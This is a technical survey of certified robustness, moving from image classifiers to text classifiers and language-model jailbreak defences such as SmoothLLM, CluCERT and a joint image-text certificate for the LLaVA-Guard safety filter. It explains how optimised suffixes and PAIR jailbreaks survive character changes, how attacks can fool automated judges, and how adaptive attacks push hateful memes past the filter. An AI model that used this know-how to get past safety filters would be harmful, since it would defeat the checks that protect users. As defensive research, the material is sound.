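Size alone is unlikely to close the gap on ImageNet. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added 0.9 points at radius 0.14 and 1.3 points at radius 1. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet categories, wider layers kept helping, but going from 64 to 128 layers did not. An earlier design called SLL, with 1.1 billion parameters, certified 23.2% of pictures at radius 0.14 on a reduced version of ImageNet, compared with 35.0% for a LipNeXt less than a quarter of its size.

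LipNeXt's lead over earlier Lipschitz networks also depends on the radius. At radius 1, LipNeXt improved on the previous certified accuracy of 14.2% by 8 points. At radius 0.14, it led BRONet by only half a point, but BRONet reached its 40.7% with synthetic training images, which LipNeXt did not use on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues have not yet trained LipNeXt on the large image-caption datasets used for modern image encoders.

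### Bound propagation and exact verification

Other methods start from a trained network. Interval bound propagation, the simplest, gives each pixel a range and computes a range for every later value in the network. If the lowest score in the correct label's range is above the highest score in every other label's range, no change to the image within the pixel ranges can alter the predicted label. The ranges tend to become too wide because the method ignores how values depend on each other. For example, if two units always hold the same value, somewhere between −0.1 and 0.1, their difference is always 0, but the method gives it a range of −0.2 to 0.2.

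Exact verification describes the network and the budget as a system of constraints and searches for an input that changes the label. Given enough time, it either finds one or proves that none exists. The problem is NP-complete, so in practice the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Mangal and colleagues cite results from a 2021 competition in which leading tools took up to five minutes per picture and settled at most 80% of cases on a small network. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues still ruled out exact verification for real-time use on networks of any interesting size, and considered the faster approximate versions too slow as well.

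### Cheaper certificates

A deployed system has to certify the picture it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. If that picture has a certificate for radius 0.5 and the attacker stayed within 0.5, the original lies inside the certified region and would have received the same label. The system can accept the label when a picture has a certificate and send the picture to a person when it doesn't. It must try to certify every picture as it arrives, so 123.5 seconds is far too long. Two methods from 2026 reduce the computation that smoothing needs, but both weaken the guarantee.

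Laplace-bridged smoothing, by Lin and colleagues, replaces the noisy copies with a calculation. It runs the original picture through the network and works out how the scores would respond to tiny changes in the pixels. From this it estimates how the scores would spread under noise, and converts that estimate into a simple distribution over class probabilities. It then draws 100,000 samples from the distribution, which takes far less time than running the network, and uses the winning label's share to compute a radius in the usual way. This cut the time per picture from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobby computer, one network's time fell from 690.9 to 1.4 seconds.

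Lin and colleagues state that the method preserves formal guarantees, but the 99.9% confidence covers only the final sampling, not the error from replacing the network's real behaviour with an approximation. Their theorem bounds part of that error when the spread of the scores is small, but the radius doesn't account for this error. The approximation also assumes that the noise is small. With σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image typically has an L2 norm of about 28, far larger than the radii in question.

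Their own results suggest that the error is large. For CIFAR-10 classifiers trained without noise, voting over real noisy copies gave a certified accuracy of 4.8% at radius 0.25, while the calculation gave 83.4%. A vote over 100,000 real copies estimates p very precisely, so the two figures would be close if the approximation were accurate. The calculation must greatly overestimate how often noisy copies keep their label, so the 83.4% is not a certified accuracy for the classifier that takes the vote.

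Proxy certificates, by Zargarbashi and colleagues, explicitly weaken the guarantee. Before deployment, the defender runs the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images of the kind the system will receive. The defender then sets a confidence threshold for a rule that needs much less computation. The rule adds noise to an image once, runs the network once, and approves the image if the network's confidence is above the threshold. The threshold must be high enough that the rule rarely approves images that failed the full certificate. After deployment, only this rule runs.

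The promise concerns an average over future pictures. At most 5% of them, in expectation, will be pictures that the rule approves although an attacker has changed the label. To allow for the attacker, the defender applies the formula for overlapping noise to the 5% and aims for a lower rate on the unaltered pictures:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ)

With σ = 0.5, the target error rate is 2.7% at radius 0.14, 0.4% at radius 0.5 and 0.08% at radius 0.75. The calculation also counts the next, unseen picture as a possible mistake, so with 500 pictures the calculated error rate is at least 1 in 501, or 0.2%. No threshold can meet the 0.08% target at radius 0.75, which explains why Zargarbashi and colleagues give no result for the basic method at that radius.

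On ImageNet at radius 0.14, the proxy reached a certified accuracy of 48.5%, compared with 56.1% for full smoothing. Certifying a picture took one pass instead of 1,950, or 51 instead of 2,000 including the vote that chooses the label. At radius 0.5, the proxy's certified accuracy fell to 28.0%, compared with 47.6% for full smoothing. The defender can run the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects a picture. At radius 0.14, this certified every picture that full smoothing did, but still took 829 passes on average.

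An attacker may be able to exploit a guarantee that holds only on average. The rule approved 56% of pictures at radius 0.14, so if mistakes reached the permitted 5% of all pictures, about 9% of the approved ones would be wrong. The measured rate was lower, at 2.3% of all pictures. But the mistakes can cluster in particular categories, and the guarantee holds only if the attacker doesn't choose the original pictures, which someone uploading to a moderation system does. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for uses that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which pictures deserve the full certificate.

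Another way to save time is to certify that an attack will be detected, without guaranteeing that the label stays the same. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. A small change that flips the label must leave the picture close to the boundary between labels, so their detector rejects pictures that are too close. On ImageNet it runs 9 to 20 times faster than smoothing. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network it rejected every successful attack they tried, but only 62% to 82% of those rejections were certified. With a budget of 0.5, one version also rejected 93.6% of unaltered pictures, and 32.2% after the classifier was adversarially trained.

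### The value of small pixel budgets

Critics of this research argue that real attackers don't work within a small pixel budget. As Mangal and colleagues summarise the objection, the budget gives attackers too little freedom, because they don't have to keep their changes invisible, and too much, because few attackers can set every pixel exactly. Attacks that don't fit the budget include the cropped and blurred phishing pages, printed eyeglass frames, T-shirts and stickers on road signs.

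The small size of the certified radii strengthens the first half of the objection. An ImageNet classifier usually receives 224 × 224 pixels with three color values each, or 150,528 numbers. A radius of 0.14 (36/255) covers changing 1,296 of those numbers, less than 1% of them, by one brightness step. Changing all of them by one step has an L2 size of 1.5, more than any ImageNet radius in the comparison above. The weakest illusions against ImageBind were limited to one step per number, so even they could fall outside such a certificate. A sticker that covers 1% of the picture and changes the numbers beneath it by half the brightness range has an L2 size of about 19.

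Mangal and colleagues reply that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement, because a classifier that changes its answer over invisible differences is unsafe whatever else attackers may do, and must be relying on features unrelated to the object in the picture. This is a good reason to pursue such certificates, but current ImageNet classifiers don't meet the requirement. Changing each number in the image by one brightness step is invisible, and most certificates don't cover it.

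The mathematics used to certify classifiers against pixel changes arguably extends to other changes. A rotation depends on only one number, the angle, so a prover can limit the angle instead of the pixels. This works only for changes that someone has thought of and can describe with a few numbers. A proof that covers rotations doesn't protect against an attacker who uses a different kind of change.

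A budget based on meaning would be closer to what people care about, but Mangal and colleagues doubt that anyone can define one precisely enough for a proof. A second network could judge whether two pictures look alike, but an attacker could then fool both networks at once. Such judges can be unreliable, as TextFooler's similarity score was. Exact guarantees are therefore limited to a narrow set of changes, and a wider set can only be tested informally. A defender can use both methods, but the certificate ends the cycle of new attacks and defences only within the narrow set.

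The critics' case would weaken if certified radii grew, and Mangal and colleagues see no theoretical barrier to this. If pictures with different labels are always at least 2ε apart, there is a function with a bounded Lipschitz constant that labels every picture correctly and is robust to changes of size ε. They argue that training with a Lipschitz bound is the most promising way to find it. The proof does not show that training can find this function with the data and networks available. When Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt for radius 1 instead of 0.14, its accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures dropped from 57.0% to 41.0%.

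## Guarantees for language models

The voting step of randomized smoothing works for text as well as images, but Gaussian noise doesn't, because words are discrete and adding a little noise to "good" doesn't produce another word. Gaussian noise also doesn't account for attacks that insert or remove words, since it leaves the input's length unchanged.

A defender can instead add noise to the vectors that represent words inside the model, but the certificate then covers only small changes to those vectors. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) notes that such certificates typically don't cover even one inserted, deleted or replaced word. Most certificates for text therefore rely on other kinds of randomness, such as masking, deleting or substituting words. Their budgets are measured in edits, using Hamming distance (the number of replaced words) or edit distance (the smallest number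 of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another).

Masking is the easiest to analyse. Suppose a review has 100 words, and each copy shows the model 10 of them at random and masks the rest. If an attacker replaces d of the n words and each copy shows s words, the share of copies that show none of the replacements is

C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. For 4 replaced words this share is 65%. Those copies are exactly what they would have been without the attack, so the attacker can influence at most 35% of the votes. If 90% of the copies originally voted "positive", at least 55% still do. With 5 replaced words the attacker can influence 42% of the votes, which could be enough to change the result, so the certified radius is 4 words. Showing fewer words would increase the radius, but it would also give the model less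 to base its answer on.

### Deleting words

Masking covers only replaced words. Huang and colleagues delete words instead, which also covers insertions and deletions, because two texts of different lengths can become identical once enough words are gone. If the program deletes each word with probability ψ, it removes all r of an attacker's substitutes from a copy with probability ψʳ. The winning label's share p can therefore fall no lower than

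p − (1 − ψʳ)

With a deletion rate of 90%, even a unanimous vote certifies at most six substitutions, because 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ falls below one half, to 0.48. A rate of 95% raises the limit to 13 but leaves the model only one word in twenty.

Long texts can usually lose a larger share of their words than short ones before a model misreads them. AdaptDel makes use of this by raising the deletion rate with the length n:

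ψ = max(0.9, 1 − k/n)

For IMDB film reviews, k is 23, so the method deletes 90% of a 230-word review and 95% of a 460-word review, leaving about 23 words in each. An attacker who inserts or deletes words also changes the deletion rate, so the proof for a fixed rate no longer applies. Huang and colleagues prove a new bound that covers the worst case for every mix of insertions, deletions and substitutions. In a second version, AdaptDel+, they choose how many words to keep for each range of lengths by testing on training data.

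The table compares both versions with CERT-ED, an earlier method that deletes 90% of a text's words regardless of its length. All three use the same language model, RoBERTa. Each cell gives the accuracy on unaltered texts, followed by the average number of certified edits, counting misclassified texts as zero.

| Task | No defence | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, one to five stars | 69.3% | 58.6%, 0.75 edits | 57.0%, 0.99 edits | 56.2%, 0.77 edits |
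| IMDB reviews, positive or negative | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2.35 edits | 88.0%, 2.86 edits | 88.1%, 2.77 edits |
| SpamAssassin emails, spam or not | 98.0% | 97.8%, 5.03 edits | 97.7%, 6.25 edits | 96.9%, 12.35 edits |
| LUN news articles, reliable or not | 99.2% | 98.2%, 4.94 edits | 97.9%, 5.65 edits | 95.1%, 10.69 edits |

The loss in accuracy depends on how much of the text the task needs. A few remaining words are often enough to identify a spam email, but rarely enough to tell a three-star review from a four-star one. On Yelp, AdaptDel loses 12 percentage points of accuracy and certifies less than one edit on average.

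Part of AdaptDel+'s lead probably comes from deleting more words rather than from adapting to length. When Huang and colleagues raised AdaptDel's minimum deletion rate from 90% to 95% on SpamAssassin, the average radius rose from 6.25 to 11.58 edits and accuracy fell by only 0.04 points. Their comparison doesn't include a fixed rate of 95%, so it can't separate the two effects. They also report that the certified region grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. The region's size is the number of distinct texts in it, and each further edit multiplies that number by a million or more, so 30 orders of magnitude amount to about five edits.

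Certifying a text takes 5,000 passes through the model, but deletion reduces the compute for each pass by shortening the copies. AdaptDel took 2.9 seconds per IMDB review on one processor, compared with 13.3 seconds for RanMASK, a masking method. Huang and colleagues used a confidence level of 95%, lower than the 99.9% usual for images.

The certified radii are small compared with the changes real attacks make. TextFooler changed 6.1% of the words when it attacked BERT on IMDB, or about 14 words in a review of average length. AdaptDel's average certificate on IMDB covers fewer than three words. When Huang and colleagues ran TextFooler against AdaptDel on 200 reviews, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 48.5%. The accuracy of an adversarially trained model without smoothing fell from 94.0% to 10.0%, so random deletion helped well beyond the certified range. CERT-ED did about as well as AdaptDel in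 this test, so a larger certified radius did not make the model more resistant to the attack.

### SmoothLLM's vote

A chatbot writes free text and has no fixed set of labels to vote on. SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a defence against jailbreaks, gets around this by reducing every answer to one question: did the model comply with a request that it should have refused? An automated judge, which is itself a classifier, decides. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, describe the procedure:

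1. Make N copies of the prompt and change a fixed share of the characters in each. The changes fall either on random positions or on one consecutive stretch.
2. Have the language model answer every copy.
3. Have the judge mark each answer as a jailbreak or not.
4. Take a majority vote and return one of the answers that agree with it. A tie counts as "no jailbreak".

Let α be the probability that changing one copy defuses the attack. The program alters the copies independently, so for a given prompt the defence succeeds with probability

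Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

If α is 0.8 and there are 10 copies, at least 5 of them defuse the attack with probability 0.994. The vote amplifies whichever outcome is more likely, so it weakens the defence when α is below one half. If α is 0.4, the defence succeeds 37% of the time with 10 copies and only about 3% of the time with 100.

This arithmetic is sound, but it needs a value for α, which SmoothLLM's certificate gets from an assumption about the attack. The certificate applies to prompts that consist of a harmful request followed by an adversarial suffix, a string of characters that an attacker optimises to make the model comply. The assumption, called k-instability, is that the attack always fails once at least k characters of the suffix have changed. Then α is at least the probability that the random changes alter k or more characters of the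 suffix.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra use the example of a 240-character prompt in which the suffix takes up 100 characters and the defence changes 24. On average, 10 of the changes land in the suffix. The probability that at least 8 land there is 0.86, so if k is 8, α is at least 0.86 and 10 copies stop the attack with probability 0.999.

This guarantee holds only against attacks that are as fragile as the assumption requires, whereas a certificate for an image classifier covers every change of a given size. Attackers have good reason to look for suffixes that survive a few typing errors, and the proof does not rule them out.

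### Attacks that survive the changes

Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two open models with 7 billion parameters. Starting from 500 harmful requests, they prepared jailbreaks with two methods: Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which optimises a suffix, and PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. They then changed more and more characters. The success rate didn't drop to zero at any threshold. It fell along a curve that levelled off, and for random changes to the optimised suffixes on Llama 2 they fitted

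success rate ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

where k is the number of changed characters. Even after very many changes, this curve predicts that 1.3% of attacks still succeed. PAIR's jailbreaks withstood more changes than the optimised suffixes did. They consist of ordinary sentences, which a model can usually still read when a few letters are wrong.

The revised certificate therefore allows for some altered suffixes still working. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if the attack succeeds with probability at most ε after at least k of the suffix's characters change. This multiplies the bound on α by 1 − ε, and setting ε to zero gives the original certificate. In the example with k = 8, an ε of 0.05 lowers this bound from 0.86 to 0.82 and the defense's guaranteed success rate from 0.999 to 0.996. If half of the altered copies still worked, the guaranteed rate would fall to about 0.45.

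A company first decides which ε it can tolerate, then reads k off the measured curve. For an ε of 0.05, the curve above gives k = 6. This is more realistic than assuming that every altered attack fails, but the definition concerns a single suffix, while the curve averages over many. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix succeeds on 5% of its altered copies, in which case the vote stops nearly all of them. It could also mean that 5% of the suffixes succeed on all of their copies, and no number of copies will stop those. An attacker who finds one such suffix can keep using it. The fitted curve never falls below a certain level, which is consistent with some suffixes being of this kind.

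The threat model also excludes attackers who adapt their suffix to the altered copies. Kumarappan and Mehrotra argue that random character changes are hard to optimise against, although they accept that an attacker could in theory do so with a substitute model. They also acknowledge that the fitted curves may not hold for other attacks and models. The revised certificate is best read as a forecast for attacks like those in the sample, since it doesn't bound what a new attack can do.

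### Two newer proposals

In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) return to tasks with a definite answer and try to certify larger changes without access to the model's weights. A language model first shortens the text to its most important words. The program then makes 1,000 copies, replacing some of the remaining words with synonyms. It groups the copies by meaning and keeps only the largest group for the vote. With ChatGPT-3.5 as the classifier, the average certified radius was 1.58 replaced words on film-review sentences, 3.51 on news topics and 1.16 on school maths problems. SelfDenoise, an earlier method in which a language model fills in masked words, reached 1.38, 3.08 and 0.92.

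In a separate test with Vicuna, CluCERT classified 91.0% of unaltered film-review sentences and 84.3% of news items correctly, about the same as SelfDenoise. Wang and colleagues don't report Vicuna's accuracy without a defence, so the drop in accuracy caused by CluCERT is unknown. CluCERT prepared the copies in about a seventh of the time SelfDenoise needed, because looking up synonyms doesn't require a language model.

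The stated guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, no replacement of up to the certified number of words changes the answer. It has three weaknesses:

- The radius applies to the shortened text, but an attacker edits the full one. A single edit there could change which words the first step keeps, and so alter the shortened text in several places.
- The proof needs copies to be identical whenever the attacker's words are among those replaced. CluCERT replaces a word with one of its own synonyms, so the attacker's choice of word still affects the copy.
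- The bound includes a factor for how often the attacker's words change the model's answer. Wang and colleagues estimate this factor by assuming that the answer is roughly independent of whether a copy contains those words, but an attacker would pick words for which that is false.

CluCERT lowered the success rate of two standard attacks. On news topics, TextBugger succeeded 29.8% of the time against CluCERT and 34.4% against SelfDenoise. This is evidence that CluCERT works as a defence, but its radii are estimates, not strict certificates.

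Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, apply masking to the model's decision to refuse or comply. They keep the system's own instructions intact, hide a random part of the user's text, and fine-tune the model to recognise harmful requests from what is left. They report that this cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. The model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for defences that change characters.

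Their certification rule as printed, however, gives radii that are too large. In the example of the 100-word text with 10 visible words and a 90% vote, it would certify 19 replaced words, although the attacker's words would then appear in 89% of the copies and could decide the vote. The correct radius is 4 words. The error affects any radius computed with the rule, but not the measured drop in attack success.

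### Edits, meaning and harm

Even if all these proofs were flawless, they would guarantee only that an answer stays the same when someone edits a text, and a small edit can change the right answer. For example, inserting "not" into "the film was good" reverses its meaning, but a classifier with a certificate for one edit must call both versions positive, so it misclassifies the edited one. Small pixel changes rarely alter the correct label of an image. The problem is less likely in long reviews than in single sentences, since one word seldom determines the sentiment of a long review, but the risk grows with the number of edits the certificate covers.

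Edit budgets also exclude most changes that preserve meaning. A paraphrase can replace nearly every word of a review and keep its verdict, but it would fall far outside a radius of 3 or even 12 edits. Huang and colleagues call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. A budget based on meaning has the same problem for text as for images, since CluCERT also has to rely on another model to judge similarity.

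A guarantee about harm would be harder still. A certificate preserves the model's behaviour on the original input, so a model that wrongly complies with a dangerous request could be certified to comply with every similarly worded one. The edit budgets also don't match the attacks. The suffix in Kumarappan and Mehrotra's example adds 100 characters to the request, so an edit certificate would have to allow for 100 inserted characters to cover it. SmoothLLM addresses harm directly, but only as its judge defines it. If the judge classifies a dangerous answer as safe, that answer is counted in the vote as a success for the defence.

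### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that difficulties of this kind affect language model research in general. Their starting point is that after a decade of work, researchers still have not solved robustness to small pixel changes, even though that problem has a clear goal, a precise limit on the attacker and a simple measure of success.

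For language models, "harmful" has no formal definition, and researchers almost always let the attacker type anything. Some also let the attacker fine-tune the model, which would be pointless against an image classifier because anyone who can retrain a classifier can make it inaccurate. It is also unclear what should count as an attack. Someone who asks a model to repeat a harmful passage gets harmful output but learns nothing about the model's weaknesses.

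The problem is harder to solve because defenders can't generate the strongest attacks automatically. Gradient methods find worse cases than people do on images, but Rando and colleagues reported in 2025 that people still beat automated methods on language models, using invented personas, long conversations and social engineering. A defence that survives an automated search may therefore fail against a person, so measured robustness is an even looser upper bound than it is for images. Designers also have little to base a proof on, because they have neither a formal goal nor a limit on inputs. Rando and colleagues list the existing defences as training on known attacks, training against disturbances inside the model, external filters and random changes to the input, and note that some of these were weaker than their first tests suggested.

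Automated judges are the biggest weakness in evaluation. Many count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless to the attacker. An attack may also fool the judge as well as the model, so that a real success is recorded as a failure. Another problem is that a defence may resemble the judge used to test it. In the extreme case, it blocks every answer that judge would flag and gets a perfect score without catching anything the judge misses. SmoothLLM runs this risk because it contains a judge, so a fair test needs a different judge or human readers. Human readers without specialist knowledge also have trouble telling whether dangerous-looking instructions would work.

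Two further problems make test results hard to compare. A model that refuses every request is perfectly safe, so tests must measure usefulness too, and no single test does this for a general assistant. Companies also update their models without notice, so two groups testing a model months apart may be testing different versions.

Rando and colleagues report three objections. One is that the problems look messier because the field has moved from toy problems to real ones. This is true, but it doesn't make progress easier to measure. Another is that jailbreaks are simpler than adversarial images in one respect, because an image classifier has to choose the right label among many, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain behaviour, whatever the context. This is partly right, since a chatbot can refuse when in doubt. But it still needs a usable definition of the behaviour to avoid, and each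 mistaken refusal makes it less useful.

The third objection is that several imperfect safeguards together might make attacks rare enough. The (k, ε) certificate suits this view, but attackers can try again. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Layered safeguards help more when the operator can detect repeated attempts and block the account, but neither version of SmoothLLM's certificate accounts for detection or blocking.

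Rando and colleagues advise researchers to say whether a paper aims to expose a danger in a deployed product or to advance scientific understanding. Showing that an attack works can be enough to expose a danger, even if nobody can measure the harm exactly. For scientific work, they recommend formal sub-problems, comparable to the small pixel budgets used in research on images. They concede that these sub-problems may also take years to solve, but see little hope for vaguer problems if researchers can't solve the formal ones.

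AdaptDel addresses a good example of that kind of sub-problem, with fixed labels, a limit on the number of edits, and a proof that others can check. The same method could in principle certify a filter that labels requests as harmful or harmless. The certificate would show that a few edits can't get a flagged request past the filter, but it would not cover a request that someone had completely reworded.

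## One certificate for an image and a text altered together

A harmless caption and a harmless picture can form a hateful meme together, so a model that accepts both text and images needs more than a certified text filter. An attacker can change the words, the pixels or both to get such a meme through. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a single certificate that covers both kinds of change. Two earlier methods each solved part of the problem.

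### Subsampling every modality

The first method extends masking to several modalities. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, divide each input into elements, such as pixels, video frames or audio frames, and each copy keeps a random selection from every modality. If modality i has nᵢ elements, of which the attacker changes rᵢ and each copy keeps kᵢ, the share of copies without any altered element is

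∏ᵢ C(nᵢ − rᵢ, kᵢ) / C(nᵢ, kᵢ)

The program draws from each modality independently, so the shares for the modalities multiply. The label is certified if its lead over the runner-up is at least twice the share of copies that the attacker can influence. The theorem holds for any number of modalities.

Wang and colleagues tested MMCert on RAVDESS, a collection of video clips in which a model has to recognise the speaker's emotion. Each clip has 108 image frames and 79,380 audio frames, and each copy kept 5 image frames and 1,000 audio frames. If the attacker changes 8 frames in each modality, 61% of the copies contain no altered frame, so the winning label needs a lead of 78 percentage points to be certified. At this budget, MMCert certified correct answers for more than 40% of the clips, while randomized ablation, an older method that draws from one pooled list of all the elements, certified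 none.

That comparison exaggerates the difference between the methods. Pooled drawing leaves about 54% of the copies unaltered, so the label needs a lead of 92 points. Both methods used only 100 copies per clip, and even 100 unanimous votes can't establish a lead of more than 87 points at the 99.9% confidence level that Wang and colleagues chose, so randomized ablation could not have certified anything. MMCert's certified accuracy fell to zero at 10 altered frames in each modality for the same reason, since the required lead there is 93 points.

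MMCert lets the attacker change an element in any way but limits how many elements change. This suits an attack on a few video frames but not faint noise across a whole picture, which alters every pixel and so exceeds any such limit.

### Noise on the image alone

Smoothing with Gaussian noise can certify a model against faint changes to the whole image. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) add this noise to the image and leave the prompt unchanged. As in SmoothLLM, a judge sorts the model's written answers into classes. These can be "harmful" and "harmless", a robot's fixed set of actions, or groups of answers with the same meaning. The most common class wins the vote, and its share of the answers determines the certified radius, as for an image classifier.

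They tested the method on LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, using harmful requests from earlier work in which attackers altered a picture to make a model comply. The average certified radius with 100 noisy copies was about half that with 10,000. On four A100 processors, certification took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and 38 seconds with 1,000. For one request, the model mostly complied when the picture was noisy, so the method could not certify a refusal.

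Seferis and colleagues also prove that the radius remains valid if the judge is wrong less than half the time. But the proof assumes the judge makes both kinds of mistake equally often. Suppose a judge recognises every harmless answer but also passes a fifth of the harmful ones. If only 44% of the answers are harmless, this judge counts 55% as harmless, and the method certifies a harmless majority even though most of the answers are harmful.

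The guarantee also applies only to the exact prompt used. Seferis and colleagues leave changes to the wording for future work.

### How the joint certificate works

Delattre and colleagues replace random tokens (words or word fragments) in the text and add Gaussian noise to the image. The filter labels each noisy image-text pair "safe" or "unsafe", and the share of "unsafe" labels is the original pair's score. The defender wants to prove that this score stays above a threshold whatever the attacker does within the two budgets.

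The proof uses a result about statistical tests that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. It has four steps:

1. Estimate the score p of the original pair. The proof uses no other information about the filter.
2. For every possible noisy copy, compare the probability that it comes from the attacked pair with the probability that it comes from the original pair. The ratio of the two is low for copies that the attack makes rarer.
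3. Construct the worst filter that still has a score of p. It labels copies "unsafe" in order of their ratio, starting with the lowest, until their probabilities under the original pair add up to p.
4. Add up the probabilities of the same copies under the attacked pair. Any filter with a score of p on the original pair must score at least this much on the attacked one.

The text noise and the image noise are independent, so the ratio for a pair is the ratio for its text multiplied by the ratio for its image. With text alone, many copies have exactly the same ratio, and the worst filter usually has to split one of these tied groups. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a knapsack problem, in which the attacker fills a bag of fixed capacity with the items that cost the defender most. Gaussian noise on the image breaks the ties, so a single cutoff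 t separates the copies that the worst filter labels "unsafe" from the rest. The defender finds t by solving

Σ p(w) · Φ( r/2σ + (σ/r) · log(t/γ(w)) ) = p

where w runs over the possible noisy texts, p(w) is the probability of w under the original text, r is the size of the image change and σ is the standard deviation of the image noise. If p′(w) is the probability of w under the attacked text, then γ(w) = p′(w)/p(w). The worst-case score is

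Σ p′(w) · Φ( r/2σ + (σ/r) · log(t/γ(w)) − r/σ )

Delattre and colleagues prove that a larger image change can only lower this score, so the defender needs to check only the largest change the budget allows. With random replacement, the result depends on how many tokens the attacker changes, not which ones, so one calculation covers every text attack of a given size.

### Why two separate certificates do not combine

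Two valid certificates can miss an attack, as a small example shows. Suppose the text has one slot that takes the value a with probability 0.9 and b with probability 0.1. The attack on the text changes these probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3. The image noise has σ = 0.5, the attacker shifts the image by 0.25, and the original score is 0.8.

If only the image changes, the formula for Gaussian noise gives a score of Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.8) − 0.25/0.5), or 0.63. If only the text changes, the worst filter puts all its "unsafe" labels on *a*, because the attack makes *a* rarer. The ratio for *a* is 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, so the score falls to 0.8 × 0.78 = 0.62.

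If both the image and the text change, the worst filter uses both modalities. When the slot holds a, it outputs "unsafe" unless the noise has pushed the image more than 1.18 standard deviations in the attacker's direction. When the slot holds b, it outputs "unsafe" only if the noise has pushed the image at least 1.52 standard deviations in the opposite direction. The table shows how the attack lowers the filter's score.

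| Value in the slot | Probability before | Labelled "unsafe" before | Probability after | Labelled "unsafe" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 88.2% | 0.7 | 75.3% |
| b | 0.1 | 6.5% | 0.3 | 2.2% |
| Overall score | | 0.80 | | 0.53 |

The attack on the text makes the value *a* rarer, and the attack on the image makes the filter less likely to output "unsafe" for either value. With a threshold of 0.6, the image certificate passes at 0.63 and the text certificate passes at 0.62, but the joint attack can lower the score to 0.53. Both certificates are correct, but each assumes that the other modality stays unchanged.

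The defender can still combine the two bounds by applying them in sequence. The image bound guarantees 0.63 with the original text, and applying the text bound to that figure gives 0.63 × 0.78 = 0.49. This guarantee is valid for the joint attack, but it is looser than the joint certificate's 0.53 and would fail a threshold of 0.5 that the joint certificate passes. No certificate based only on the original score can guarantee more than 0.53, because the filter in the table reaches that value.

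### The test on hateful memes

Delattre and colleagues applied the certificate to LLaVA-Guard, a vision-language model that reads an image, a text and a written safety policy and answers "Safe" or "Unsafe". They took memes from the Hateful Memes dataset, erased the captions from the pictures, and kept the 400 pairs in which LLaVA-Guard accepted the picture and the caption separately but rejected them together. The attacker tries to make LLaVA-Guard accept a pair by appending tokens to the caption and changing the picture within an L2 budget.

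The comparison with single-modality smoothing covers only the roughly 100 pairs for which at least one method gave a useful certificate. The program made 10,000 noisy copies of each pair and replaced each appended token with probability 0.25.

| Certificate | Average image radius | Average number of appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Joint | 3.76, with one appended token | 3.07 |

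The two joint averages don't hold at the same time, because a larger text budget leaves less room for changes to the image. With three appended tokens and an image radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 38% for image noise with σ = 0.5 and 36% for σ = 1. At five or more tokens, almost nothing was certified. If the 38% refers to the selected 100 pairs, it represents 38 pairs, less than a tenth of the original 400.

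Raising the replacement probability increases the text budget but certifies fewer pairs. At a probability of 0.1, the method certified 82% of the examples, with an average text budget of 2.3 tokens. At a probability of 1, it certified 41%, with a budget of 8 tokens. At that setting the program overwrites everything the attacker appends, so their choice of tokens hardly matters. All the percentages in this comparison are multiples of 1/17, so it may have used as few as 17 examples.

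On MM-SafetyBench, a broader collection of 1,680 image-text pairs, the averages were similar, at 3.62 tokens and an image radius of 3.37. Only 7.5% of those pairs were harmful only when the image and text were combined, so these averages describe a small part of what a safety filter has to catch.

### A threshold of one copy in 22,000

The image radii are not comparable to the far smaller radii of 0.14 to 1 typical of certified ImageNet classifiers, because an ImageNet certificate requires the winning label to keep a majority of the votes. Delattre and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0046%, so the filter rejects a pair if more than about one noisy copy in 22,000 is "unsafe". When exactly half of the copies are "unsafe", a majority rule gives an image radius of zero, while this threshold gives 3.9σ.

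The threshold is conservative, as Delattre and colleagues say, in that it makes the filter favor rejecting content, but it also makes a rejection much easier to certify. The filter would reject a harmless pair after very few false alarms among its noisy copies. The tests on memes don't measure how often this would happen, because they contain only pairs that the filter should reject. Clearing a harmless pair would also take more computation. If all 10,000 copies were classified as "safe", the true share of "unsafe" copies could still be as high as 0.046% at 99% confidence, ten times the threshold. Ruling out a share above the threshold would take about 100,000 copies.

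The threshold also matters for the adaptive attack. Delattre and colleagues alternated between improving the appended tokens and improving the image change, with the aim of making as many noisy copies as possible look safe. They ran this attack on 20 examples:

| Attacker's budgets | "Safe" result |
|---|---|
| Both at the certified limit | 74.3% |
| Image budget tripled | 76.6% |
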